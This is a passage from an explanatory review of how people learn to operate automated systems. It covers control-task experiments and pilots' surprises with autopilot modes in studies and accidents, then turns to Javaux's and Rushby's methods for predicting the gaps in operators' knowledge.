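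Participants showed more knowledge of the sugar factory on better-matched tests, giving good answers when asked what they would do in situations taken from their own training. Marescaux (1997) reviewed this and related work in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* and concluded that the knowledge appears to be accessible to consciousness, whether measured by an objective test or by verbal reports. He found little evidence for the strong separation between control and verbal knowledge that earlier researchers had proposed.

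Dienes and Berry agreed that suitable tests detected people's knowledge, but thought this missed part of the ordinary meaning of "unconscious". A person may give the right answer without knowing that they know it. They called this knowledge below the *subjective threshold*, as opposed to the *objective threshold*, below which a person cannot give the right answer at all. There are two tests for it. The guessing criterion is met when people answer better than chance while believing they are guessing. The zero-correlation criterion is met when they are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

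The evidence that people can learn unconsciously comes mainly from experiments with letter strings. In experiments by Chan in 1992, people who had only memorised strings were about as confident when wrong as when right, and the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.20. The correlation was 0.54 for people who had looked for rules, although they were no more accurate overall. Dienes and three colleagues later found that people classified strings well above chance even when they thought they were guessing. A second task reduced accuracy only for answers in which people had some confidence, which suggests that those answers draw on a different kind of knowledge from the apparent guesses.

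A sceptic can reply that participants who say "I'm guessing" may just mean "I'm not very sure". Dienes and Berry also acknowledged that nobody had yet applied their criteria to control tasks. The main evidence from those tasks was that many participants remarked that they were guessing or relying on intuition.

In 1998, Dienes and Fahey tested whether people succeed in familiar situations because they consciously remember meeting them. If so, people should do better in situations they recognise. Twenty volunteers practised running the factory, then saw each of the 12 output levels twice, once to choose a workforce and once to say whether they had met that level before. How well they chose was unrelated to whether they recognised the level.

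An experiment this small might easily miss a relation, so Dienes and Fahey also calculated how often people would both choose well and recognise the level if all their improvement from practice depended on recognition. The actual rate was 11 percentage points lower, a statistically reliable difference. Data from the delayed computer person gave a similar result.

However, the recognition test may have measured a general sense of familiarity instead of memory for a particular occasion. People were more likely to say "old" to a level when it or neighbouring levels had come up often, and Dienes and Fahey could not rule out that they were judging by familiarity. If so, the test does not meet the information criterion.

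People may also appear to perform at chance on an awareness test because the experiment is too small to detect what they know. Suppose people have a little conscious knowledge, enough to get 55% of yes-or-no questions right. If 20 people answer 12 questions each, the experiment will still miss that knowledge about two times out of three, by the usual standard of significance. In *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (2016), Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks examined this problem in contextual cueing experiments, where people learn to find a target faster in layouts that repeat. Most of the individual awareness tests had found no conscious knowledge, but the combined results showed a small amount. The same statistical argument applies to control tasks, although they differ from visual search.

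### What holds for users either way

Even if people are partly conscious of what they learn by using a machine, there is still evidence that they do best in situations like those they have met. That evidence comes from comparing familiar situations with new ones, so it does not depend on whether people are aware of what they know. They also still learn to do something well before they can explain it, whether because the knowledge is unconscious or because it is just hard to piece together into an explanation. A skilled user will still see less of what happens when the machine is poorly controlled.

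Asking users how a system works may reveal little, but asking what they would do in a particular situation can show both what they know and where they have no answer. This weakens the idea that questions cannot uncover what people learn by using a system. There is also less reason to think that being able to explain a system makes somebody worse at operating it, because the negative correlations behind that idea were weak and could also be explained by narrow experience.

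Dienes and Fahey also tested whether people could tell that a situation was new. People correctly judged whether they had met a situation before in 64% of cases with the sugar factory and 74% with the computer people, when guessing would have been right half the time. These situations were only numbers or degrees of friendliness, and unfamiliar conditions in daily life are sometimes much more obvious. But when a new situation looks much like an old one, people may repeat an action that used to work without realising that they have never tried it there.

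## Pilots surprised by their autopilots, 1983–2013

People who supervise a machine that runs itself make few decisions, so they have fewer chances to learn than the managers of the simulated sugar factory, who made every decision and saw the result. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences for industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the result and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced manual operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge of the process fades too. In her view, people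 develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it works, so they cannot learn it in a classroom. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is abnormal, which takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants then relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Simulators can provide some of this practice, but not for faults that nobody has foreseen.

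Her argument rests on scattered studies, mostly of process control. Researchers studying pilots found a somewhat different problem. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, concluded that pilots had most difficulty moving between levels of automatic control, and less with switching from automatic to manual flying, which was the usual worry.

### Modes that change by themselves

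An airliner's autopilot has many modes, each with its own targets and way of reaching them. On the Boeing 737-300, one mode climbs or descends at a chosen vertical speed, and another, called level change, takes the aircraft to a new altitude while holding a chosen airspeed. A more elaborate mode, VNAV (vertical navigation), follows a vertical path that the flight management computer calculates. A separate system, the autothrottle, moves the thrust levers. Pilots select modes with buttons and knobs, but the system also changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when protection is needed. If a pilot selects a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change. The rate of climb may then change sharply without any action by the pilots. A short label on the display in front of each pilot shows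 the new mode.

A pilot's action can also change the mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, and the aircraft began descending with its engines at idle. Normally he would also have had to pull a knob to start that kind of descent, but within those 200 feet selecting the altitude was enough. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

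### What the pilots had learned

Surveys by Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods then used a survey, observations of training and a simulator study to find out what surprised pilots. They published their findings in papers in 1992, 1994 and 1995.

The survey went to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. Their reports included 38 about how VNAV calculated or followed its path and 28 about mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 had little to do with the pilots' mental models. They concerned the computer rejecting what pilots typed, often because the airline was running three versions of the software that required different formats.

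In nine of the VNAV reports, the aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent. One crew had cruised at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 at air traffic control's request, and had not changed the altitude in the computer. While they worked out why the aircraft wasn't descending, its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. A crew that usually cruises at the planned altitude has little chance to notice that the automatic descent depends on the actual altitude matching the one in the computer.

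Only 15% of the pilots answered the survey, so it cannot show how common such surprises are. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered basic operations within a few sessions, but many still had trouble with complex or novel situations in the last sessions.

The third study used a training simulator. Of the 20 volunteers, 14 had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other 6 were finishing their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor who played both the other pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods filled the flight with situations from their earlier studies and asked questions during quiet periods.

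Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on less usual matters:

| What the pilots had to do or explain | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Reject a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
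| State when the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depends on altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once it is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the computer holds speed on a VNAV path descent | 9 answered correctly |

Experience made a large difference to only three of the tasks. One was programming a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, which five of the six trainees failed to do and all the experienced pilots managed. Five of the six trainees also forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Ordinary passenger flights probably give pilots plenty of practice at such things, but they give much less practice at rejecting a take-off.

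Pilots may also not realise what they are missing. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that many were overconfident, because pilots had more problems in the simulator than the surveys had suggested.

These figures come from a small group of volunteers on one type of aircraft. Many of the figures measure what pilots could explain, and they may understate what pilots could do, because the laboratory studies showed that people can often do more than they can explain. This is less of a concern for the take-off question, which asked pilots what they would do.

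### Rejecting a take-off below 64 knots

The autothrottle on the 737-300 behaves differently in the early and later parts of the take-off run:

1. The pilot advances the thrust levers and presses a button. The autothrottle, in a mode called N1, then drives the levers to take-off thrust.
2. At 64 knots it changes to a mode called THR HOLD and stops driving the levers.
3. If the pilot rejects the take-off after that and pulls the levers to idle, they stay there. According to Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, this movement also disconnects the autothrottle.
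4. If the pilot does the same thing below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays in N1. As soon as the pilot lets go, it pushes the levers forward again, adding thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

The right procedure below 64 knots is to disconnect the autothrottle and then close the levers. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the first step and described only closing the levers, using reverse thrust and braking manually. When asked directly about disconnecting, three realised they had forgotten it. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". One of the four who answered correctly thought he was following standard procedure and did not know what the step prevented.

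Javaux points out that pilots usually practise rejected take-offs near the highest speed at which they can still stop on the runway, which is sensible because those are the most dangerous cases. But a pilot trained this way has only seen closing the levers work, so the 64-knot limit stays hidden however often they practise at high speed. This explanation is a good inference, but Sarter and Woods did not record how each pilot had trained.

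Three of the 16 pilots could describe what the autothrottle did during take-off but had not used that knowledge when planning how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. Similarly, in Berry and Broadbent's factory experiments, instruction improved people's answers to questions about the factory but not their control of it.

Nobody in this study actually stopped an aircraft. A pilot who felt the levers move might pull them back and hold them, and at such a low speed there is usually plenty of runway left. But Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready to counter it.

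### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report in 2014.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain with fewer than 50 hours on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so they approached by eye in clear weather. They were too high, and the captain selected flight level change, the 777's version of level change, apparently to get down faster. But the crew had already set the control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

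The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. In flight level change, this put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, where it stayed on but no longer controlled speed. He expected it to add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have done in its speed mode. The 777 also has a function that can activate an armed but inactive autothrottle when the speed falls too far, but it does not work in HOLD. The Airbus A320, which he had flown before, adds thrust by itself near a stall, so flying it could have encouraged him to expect the same of the 777.

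The crew had chosen a speed of 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. Switching off both flight directors, which give pilots steering cues, would have put the autothrottle into speed mode, but they had left one on. The aircraft's behaviour therefore depended on the selected mode, the pilot's movement of the levers and a switch on the other pilot's side. A pilot could come to believe over hundreds of flights that the autothrottle maintains the chosen speed, without discovering any of this.

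The NTSB found several causes besides the mode. Its statement of probable cause began with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, followed by the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. The other contributing factors were poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

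The pilot's expectation explains why he left the levers at idle, but not why nobody in the cockpit acted on the airspeed indicator in about the last half-minute. A crew that had flown a steadier approach, or abandoned a bad one sooner, would probably have survived the same misunderstanding.

However, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot had questioned Boeing's design during certification of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle had the same exception. The European Aviation Safety Agency also recommended avoiding such exceptions.

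### Are the pilots or the machines at fault?

In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. Its autopilot could not use the rudder and countered the resulting turn by holding one wing down. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that they go unnoticed until they are out of control.

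The NTSB blamed the captain for concentrating on the engine and failing to monitor his instruments, and added that he had relied too much on the autopilot. Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994), in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, mainly blamed a design that let automatic systems act independently without adequately showing what they were doing.

The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* (Baxter, Besnard and Riley) retells it from the official report. The first officer accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The captain noticed within seconds and told him to disengage it, but he did not. The crew then engaged the autopilot and tried to push the nose down while the autopilot moved the stabiliser on the tail to raise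 it. At a higher altitude, pushing hard on the control yoke would have disconnected the autopilot, but the designers had disabled that feature below 1,500 feet. The pilots could not explain the aircraft's behaviour even though they knew which mode they were in, but the designers had made the effect of the push depend on altitude.

Three further studies suggest that design contributes to these surprises. Javaux argued that the 737's rules are hard to learn because the same intention requires different actions in different conditions, as with the 64-knot limit or an altitude-hold button that stops working during the final approach. The display adds to the confusion because the name "level change" appears on the button but never among the mode labels. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, traced autopilots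 through successive aircraft and found that manufacturers had extended them piece by piece, apparently without a consistent overall model. They also surveyed pilots about difficult mode changes and counted the independent paths through the logic behind those changes. The changes that pilots called complex had many such paths. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them*, linked the usability of cockpit automation to how many sequences of actions pilots must memorise.

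In a larger questionnaire study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain why correctly working automation had done something unexpected. The 178 pilots who gave usable answers each responded to three of five scenarios. In the scenario where an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty with that turn. Only 29% gave only acceptable explanations when an aircraft ignored a change of runway, and 21% when it missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent. Both behaviours depend on calculations inside the flight computer that pilots cannot see.

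Neither rank nor hours in automated aircraft predicted how well the pilots answered, even though the captains averaged about 9,400 such hours and the first officers about 2,100. If pilots picked up the missing knowledge through ordinary use, those with more experience should have done better. The result fits the idea that more flying under the same conditions does not reveal a system's hidden behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what pilots would do in the air, because explaining an event is a different task from handling it, and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew.

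Mauro and colleagues nevertheless recommended better training. They thought automation has to be complex because flight conditions are complex, and that pilots could learn more about what each mode controls and which information it uses. Pilots' explanations of the same system also differed considerably on four of the five scenarios, so knowledge must account for some of the variation. A proper comparison would test similar pilots with different displays after the same training, and with the same displays after different training. Neither Mauro and colleagues nor Sarter and Woods did this.

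The two causes also reinforce each other. Sarter and Woods argued that weak feedback makes it harder for pilots to notice and correct a mistaken belief, so a poor display can produce a gap in knowledge that looks like the pilot's failing. But pilots may not use information even when it is displayed. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which 11 of 12 pilots strayed well off their intended path after mode changes they had not commanded, although the display labelled every change normally.

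Regulators have treated the problem as a matter of both pilots' knowledge and system design. The journalist David Learmount reported that the Nagoya crash prompted the FAA to review how crews interact with automation, and that the review found considerable evidence of poor understanding among pilots. In 2006, Rosenkrans reports, American and European authorities introduced new design standards for automatic flight systems, asking manufacturers to consider known sources of confusion, such as similar knobs for speed and heading.

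*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument from automation to training, procedures and design. It criticises specialists for using all of these to control variation in how people work, when few of their solutions would succeed without that variation. The two pilots who would have held the thrust levers back "just in case" are a small example, since they might have stopped the aircraft without knowing the rule.

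## Predicting which conditions users will fail to learn, 1997–2002

Sarter and Woods found the gaps in pilots' knowledge by studying people who were already flying the aircraft, when the autopilot was in service and expensive to change. In the late 1990s Denis Javaux, who studied the psychology of work at the University of Liège, tried to predict the gaps from the autopilot's logic alone, so that a manufacturer could look for them in a design that nobody had flown yet. He did the work in the training department of the Belgian airline Sabena, on the same family of 737s that Sarter and Woods had used. Javaux complained that researchers kept calling cockpit automation "too complex", but that nobody had defined complexity in a way that would help reduce it.

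### The autopilot as a list of rules

He began by writing down the rules for when each mode engages, disengages and becomes armed, meaning ready to engage by itself. This was harder than he expected because the airline's operations manual scattered the facts about a single mode over several sections, and in places it was incomplete or wrong. A pilot with only the manual could not have learned all the rules. He also had to use a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and sessions in the simulator. He found 44 rules for just four of the modes that control climbing, descending and levelling off, and guessed that the whole autopilot had more than a hundred, perhaps more than two hundred.

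Each rule is a statement in logic. For example, the 737's vertical speed mode engages when

The condition holds when all three of these are true: altitude capture is engaged, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the new altitude differs from the old one by more than 100 feet.

Altitude capture mode gradually levels the aircraft off as it approaches the selected altitude. So a pilot who turns the altitude knob during the level-off changes the mode as well as the selected altitude.

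Javaux first tried to score each rule by the amount of checking it requires. A pilot who wants to know whether the rule above will take effect can check its three conditions one at a time and stop at the first false one. If each condition is as likely to be false as true, the pilot always makes the first check, makes the second check half the time, and makes the third a quarter of the time. The average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 checks. Javaux wrote a program to calculate this average for each of the 44 rules.

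The rules for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed by pressing a button scored well above the others, because a pilot needs extra steps to engage these modes once the aircraft is following the landing beams. Pilots studied by Sarter and Woods had also had trouble leaving the approach mode, so the high scores matched a real difficulty. But a score can't be used to identify which condition a pilot will be missing or what the pilot will do wrong. Each rule is also scored separately, although pilots learn many similar rules together. Javaux decided that the measure was of little use for predicting errors.

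The halves in that sum are another weakness, because two joined conditions always score 1.5, whether both vary from flight to flight or one holds on 999 flights out of 1,000. These are very different rules for someone who learns by using the machine.

### Conditions that are nearly always met

Javaux's next attempt used two frequencies. The *rule frequency* is how often a rule comes into play. The *conditional frequency* is how often a particular condition is true on those occasions. One can be low while the other is high. For example, go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away, are rare, but some of the conditions in the go-around rules are true in nearly every one.

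"Those occasions" have to include the times when a pilot tries to use the rule and fails, as they do in Javaux's examples. If he had counted only successes, every joined condition would have a frequency of 100%, because the rule takes effect only when all of them are true.

Javaux proposed that a low rule frequency weakens the memory of the whole rule, while a high conditional frequency removes the condition from it, so that the pilot remembers a shorter version. He called the second effect frequential simplification. The conditional frequency is 1 − *p* in the earlier calculation of how long a user may go without meeting an exception. The user in that calculation had never known about the exception, but Javaux thought that pilots can forget even a condition they were once taught.

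The whole method then runs as follows:

1. Write every mode change as a logical rule.
2. Estimate how often each rule comes into play.
3. For each condition in the rule, estimate how often it is true on those occasions.
4. Delete the conditions that are almost always true, and mark any rule so rare that pilots may forget all of it.
5. Look for a general rule that fits several modes, and for modes to which pilots might wrongly extend it.
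6. Compare the resulting rules with the real ones. Each difference is a predicted gap in knowledge, and the situations in which it matters are where to expect errors.

Javaux did this by hand and hoped to turn it into an algorithm. To do so, he would have needed a cut-off for "almost always", but in 1998 he had described such frequencies only as close to one.

The altitude hold button is his clearest example. Pressing it makes the aircraft level off where it is, provided that the autopilot is not following the glide slope, the radio beam that leads an aircraft down to the runway. The full rule is

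(glide slope mode is not engaged) AND (the pilot presses the button).

Pilots use the button several times on a normal flight, nearly always when the aircraft is far from the beam. Occasionally a controller asks an aircraft on final approach to stop descending, and then the condition matters. Javaux argued that by then many pilots remember only that pressing the button makes the aircraft level off. They press it and nothing happens, so they press it again. Instructors and researchers had seen pilots do this repeatedly.

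The shorter rule is worth using until then. If the condition holds in 99 attempts out of 100, a pilot who forgets it saves a check every time and is wrong once. Pressing again is also a sensible response to a button that has always worked before. But the pilot soon finds out that something is wrong, because levelling off should begin right after the press.

Even a pilot who remembered the condition would still have to work out how to meet it. In Javaux's account, a pilot plans by taking a rule, crossing off the conditions that are already true and turning the rest into actions. A pilot flying level at 6,000 feet who is told to descend to 4,000 and wants to use level change is left with two easy actions, selecting the new altitude and pressing the button. On the glide slope, the altitude hold rule leaves "disengage the glide slope mode", which takes several actions because it is another mode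 change with conditions of its own. One way is to disconnect the autopilot, switch off both flight directors, engage the autopilot again and only then press altitude hold, all while remembering the original goal. Javaux called this *rule chaining*, and he thought that the forgotten condition and the chain together explained why so many pilots had failed at this task.

### A general rule stretched too far

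Nobody is likely to store a hundred or more rules separately, and Javaux supposed that pilots look for patterns among them. Some of these patterns are sound. For example, pushing or pulling hard enough on the control column takes the 737 out of any of the four modes he studied, so one general rule can replace four. Inferential simplification, his second mechanism, occurs when a pilot applies such a rule to a mode where it does not hold.

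In a go-around with both autopilots engaged, the go-around mode climbs towards the altitude that the pilots have set for a missed approach. Near that altitude, altitude capture is supposed to take over and level the aircraft off. It does so only if two further conditions are met:

- When the go-around began, the target altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft.
- The stabiliser on the tail is in a position that a single autopilot can work with.

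Both conditions are true in most go-arounds, because the missed-approach altitude is high enough at most airports and the modes in use just before a go-around usually leave the stabiliser within limits. Javaux therefore expected pilots to drop both conditions and keep only the rule that altitude capture takes over from go-around when the aircraft nears its target altitude.

This shortened rule is identical to the one that holds for level change, vertical speed and take-off. Go-around also resembles the take-off mode, so a pilot has good reason to assume it follows the same rule. Because go-arounds are rare, the pilot's memory of the true rule is too weak to correct the mistake. The two errors have different origins but lead to the same belief, and each reinforces the other.

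If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs past the altitude at which it should have levelled off. The pilot gets much less warning than with the dead button, because none of the pilot's actions has failed and the only problem is that an expected change has not happened. A steady red light shows that the stabiliser is out of position, but its meaning is not obvious, and it is at the edge of the pilot's vision when most pilots are looking at the main display.

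Pilots can also forget a rule entirely. Javaux found that the 737's automatic switch from vertical speed to level change happens so rarely that some pilots did not know the rule existed.

### How far to trust the predictions

Javaux compared his 44 rules with the difficulties reported by Sabena's instructors and in the literature. The method, together with rule chaining and the layout of the controls, explained most, and perhaps all, of these difficulties. This is encouraging, but he knew about many of them while he was developing the explanation, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can predict unknown errors.

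The better evidence is that in several cases the method predicted a difficulty that nobody had mentioned, and the instructors then confirmed it. He doesn't say how many such cases there were, or list cases where the method wrongly predicted difficulty, such as a condition that is nearly always true but that pilots remember well. Those cases are needed to judge how selective the method is, because a method that predicted trouble with every rare exception would also catch all the real problems.

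The frequencies are another weak point. Recording them on real flights would have taken a long time, so Javaux asked instructors to estimate them. He admitted that this was inaccurate and that some of the instructors rarely flew ordinary flights. The method also risks circularity, because instructors both supplied the frequencies and judged the predictions. An instructor who thinks a condition never matters may also be more likely to agree that pilots forget it.

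Javaux called the results preliminary. He planned to send a questionnaire about frequencies to five or six instructors who flew regularly, assess pilots' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and check the predicted errors in a simulator. The last two steps would have been real tests of the method.

Even if the predicted gaps are real, forgetting may not be the cause. The manual left out some of the rules, so pilots may never have learned them. If pilots forget rare conditions as they use the system, those fresh from training should know more of these conditions than pilots with thousands of hours. If they never learned the conditions, there should be no such difference. Sarter and Woods found that experience made little difference to most of their tasks, which does not particularly support forgetting, but they had only six trainees. The cause matters to an airline deciding whether to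 provide refresher training or improve the manual. It matters less for predicting where pilots will go wrong, since a rarely relevant condition is a likely gap in both cases.

*A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002) proposed the method for finite-state systems in general and named implicit learning as the process that shapes what users know about them. The laboratory work makes this reasonable. Cleeremans and McClelland trained a small network on sequences of lights, and it retained earlier elements only to the extent that they improved its predictions. A condition that is always true would not improve them. But the people in the laboratory experiments had not been taught the rules, whereas pilots train for weeks and can look things up.

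### Running the machine and the user side by side

A forgotten condition does harm only if some sequence of events makes it matter, and a person reading a list of rules may easily overlook that sequence. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed having a computer search for it. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), first presented at a workshop in Liège in 1999, described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as finite-state machines. A program ran the two together through every possible sequence of events. Where they did not match, it printed the sequence that had led there. Engineers call this kind of exhaustive search *model checking*, and they were already using it on computer hardware and communication protocols.

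Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Aircraft strayed from their assigned altitude five times, and Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, had described one case in detail. The crew was flying level at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed the altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched by itself to capture mode to begin levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute.

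The aircraft climbed straight through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

His diagnosis was wrong. The capture had armed, but on this autopilot it disarms as soon as the capture mode takes over. When the captain turned the wheel, he took the autopilot out of the capture mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. The only sign of this vulnerability was that the letters ALT had disappeared from one window of the display.

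Adjusting the rate of climb while the capture is armed is quite ordinary, and it would have done no harm earlier in the climb, but there is a hidden condition that the autopilot must not have begun to level off. Since levelling off takes up only a small part of a climb, Javaux would have expected pilots to drop this sort of condition.

Rushby left out altitudes, speeds and rates of climb, and described the machine with two variables:

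- The *pitch mode* is vertical speed, constant airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold.
- *Capture armed* is true or false.

Six events can change them. The pilot can select any mode except altitude capture, or press a button that arms or disarms the capture. The aircraft can come near the selected altitude or reach it. If it comes near while the capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes altitude capture and *capture armed* becomes false. When it reaches that altitude, the pitch mode becomes altitude hold.

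The pilot's model needs only one variable, whether the capture is *on*. Pressing the button turns it on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. The model rests on a simple idea of the autopilot: the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether it stops. A pilot might well know about the separate capture mode and still think of it as just how the autopilot levels off, with no effect on what to press.

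The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

capture on = (capture armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture).

The condition requires the pilot to believe that the aircraft will level off if, and only if, it will. The program took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to find three events that break this condition.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot's model: capture on | Do they agree? |
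|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is what happened to the MD-88 crew, except that their case also involved the constant-airspeed mode. In the third row, the pilot's model is already simpler than the machine, but the difference has no effect until the pilot acts. A pilot who never touches the controls during a level-off could keep this model for a whole career without having reason to doubt it.

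### Repairs that bring new surprises

In 1997 Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had found the same fault by reading a formal description of the autopilot. They were looking for features that tend to confuse operators, such as mode changes that the pilot does not command. They suggested that the capture should stay armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude. Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the program again.

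The original sequence no longer caused trouble, but the program found another sequence that did. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway through the climb, the repaired machine disarmed the capture, while in the pilot's model it was still on. A pilot who then resumed the climb would have flown through the selected altitude, as before. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold suspended the capture instead of disarming it.

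The third run produced a different disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button during the level-off, the capture was disarmed in both the pilot's model and the machine, but the autopilot stayed in its capture mode and levelled off anyway. The original design had a version of this problem too. Rushby saw no obvious best solution, and for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the button during a level-off. After this change, the program searched all seven states the machine could reach and found no disagreement.

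Whether this last repair works depends on what the analyst puts into the pilot's model. In Rushby's description, the press has no effect on the pilot's model either. The model matches the system only if the pilot knows that the button has no effect during a level-off, or at least notices that it did nothing. This is a rare exception to a rule that otherwise always works, much like the 737's altitude hold button on the glide slope. If pilots forget this exception, as Javaux's account would predict, the mismatch returns.

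Leveson and Palmer had not reported the problem with altitude hold, though they had warned that their repair might interfere with other aims of the design and make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes. Rushby argued that checking a repair with a program avoids relying on a person to think of the sequence that exposes a problem. Each run took a fraction of a second once he had written the description.

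He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. As expected, the program found many disagreements between pilot and machine. He then added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the machine and the pilot now agreed after every pilot action. But the simulated pilot always looks at the light and reads it correctly. On the real display, the same information was conveyed by the disappearance of three letters, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice it.

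Rushby acknowledged that the example proved little. He meant only to show how the approach works, so he did not know whether his description matched a real MD-88, and he knew about the surprise before he wrote the pilot's model. The program also ignores likelihood, so it treats a coincidence of a tenth of a second the same as something that happens on every flight. It tries physically impossible sequences too, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it, and an analyst may have to discard the false alarms. Palmer (1999) applied the same program to an automation surprise himself in *Murphi busts an altitude*, which suggests that researchers outside computer science could use it.

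A result of "no error found" therefore applies only to the machine as described and to the one mental model that the analyst chose for the pilot. Rushby did not claim more, since he was searching for faults rather than proving that there were none. He also noted that his approach does not deal with pilots who recall the wrong model or are overloaded with other tasks.

### Where the pilot's model should come from

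Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined Javaux's theory of what pilots forget with Rushby's method for finding the consequences of any model. Javaux had lacked a quick way to work out what his theory implied, and Rushby had been making up the models he analysed. They applied the combined approach to a problem that had occurred several times on airline flights with the Airbus A320.

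In one of the A320's autopilot modes, the aircraft descends at a chosen vertical speed, even if it gets faster than the pilot intended. As a safeguard, when the aircraft reaches its maximum permitted speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that gives priority to airspeed and heads for the altitude selected on the control panel. In a descent, that altitude is nearly always below the aircraft, so the aircraft keeps descending, but less steeply.

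The exception arises from a series of reasonable steps. A controller holds the aircraft level during the approach, so it is too high by the time the controller lets it continue. Following Airbus's advice, the crew descends steeply at a chosen vertical speed and sets the panel to the go-around altitude, which is above them. They extend the flaps a little early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed below the aircraft's current speed. The autopilot switches modes and starts to climb towards the selected altitude. The Asiana crew at San Francisco ran into the same problem through a different sequence of steps.

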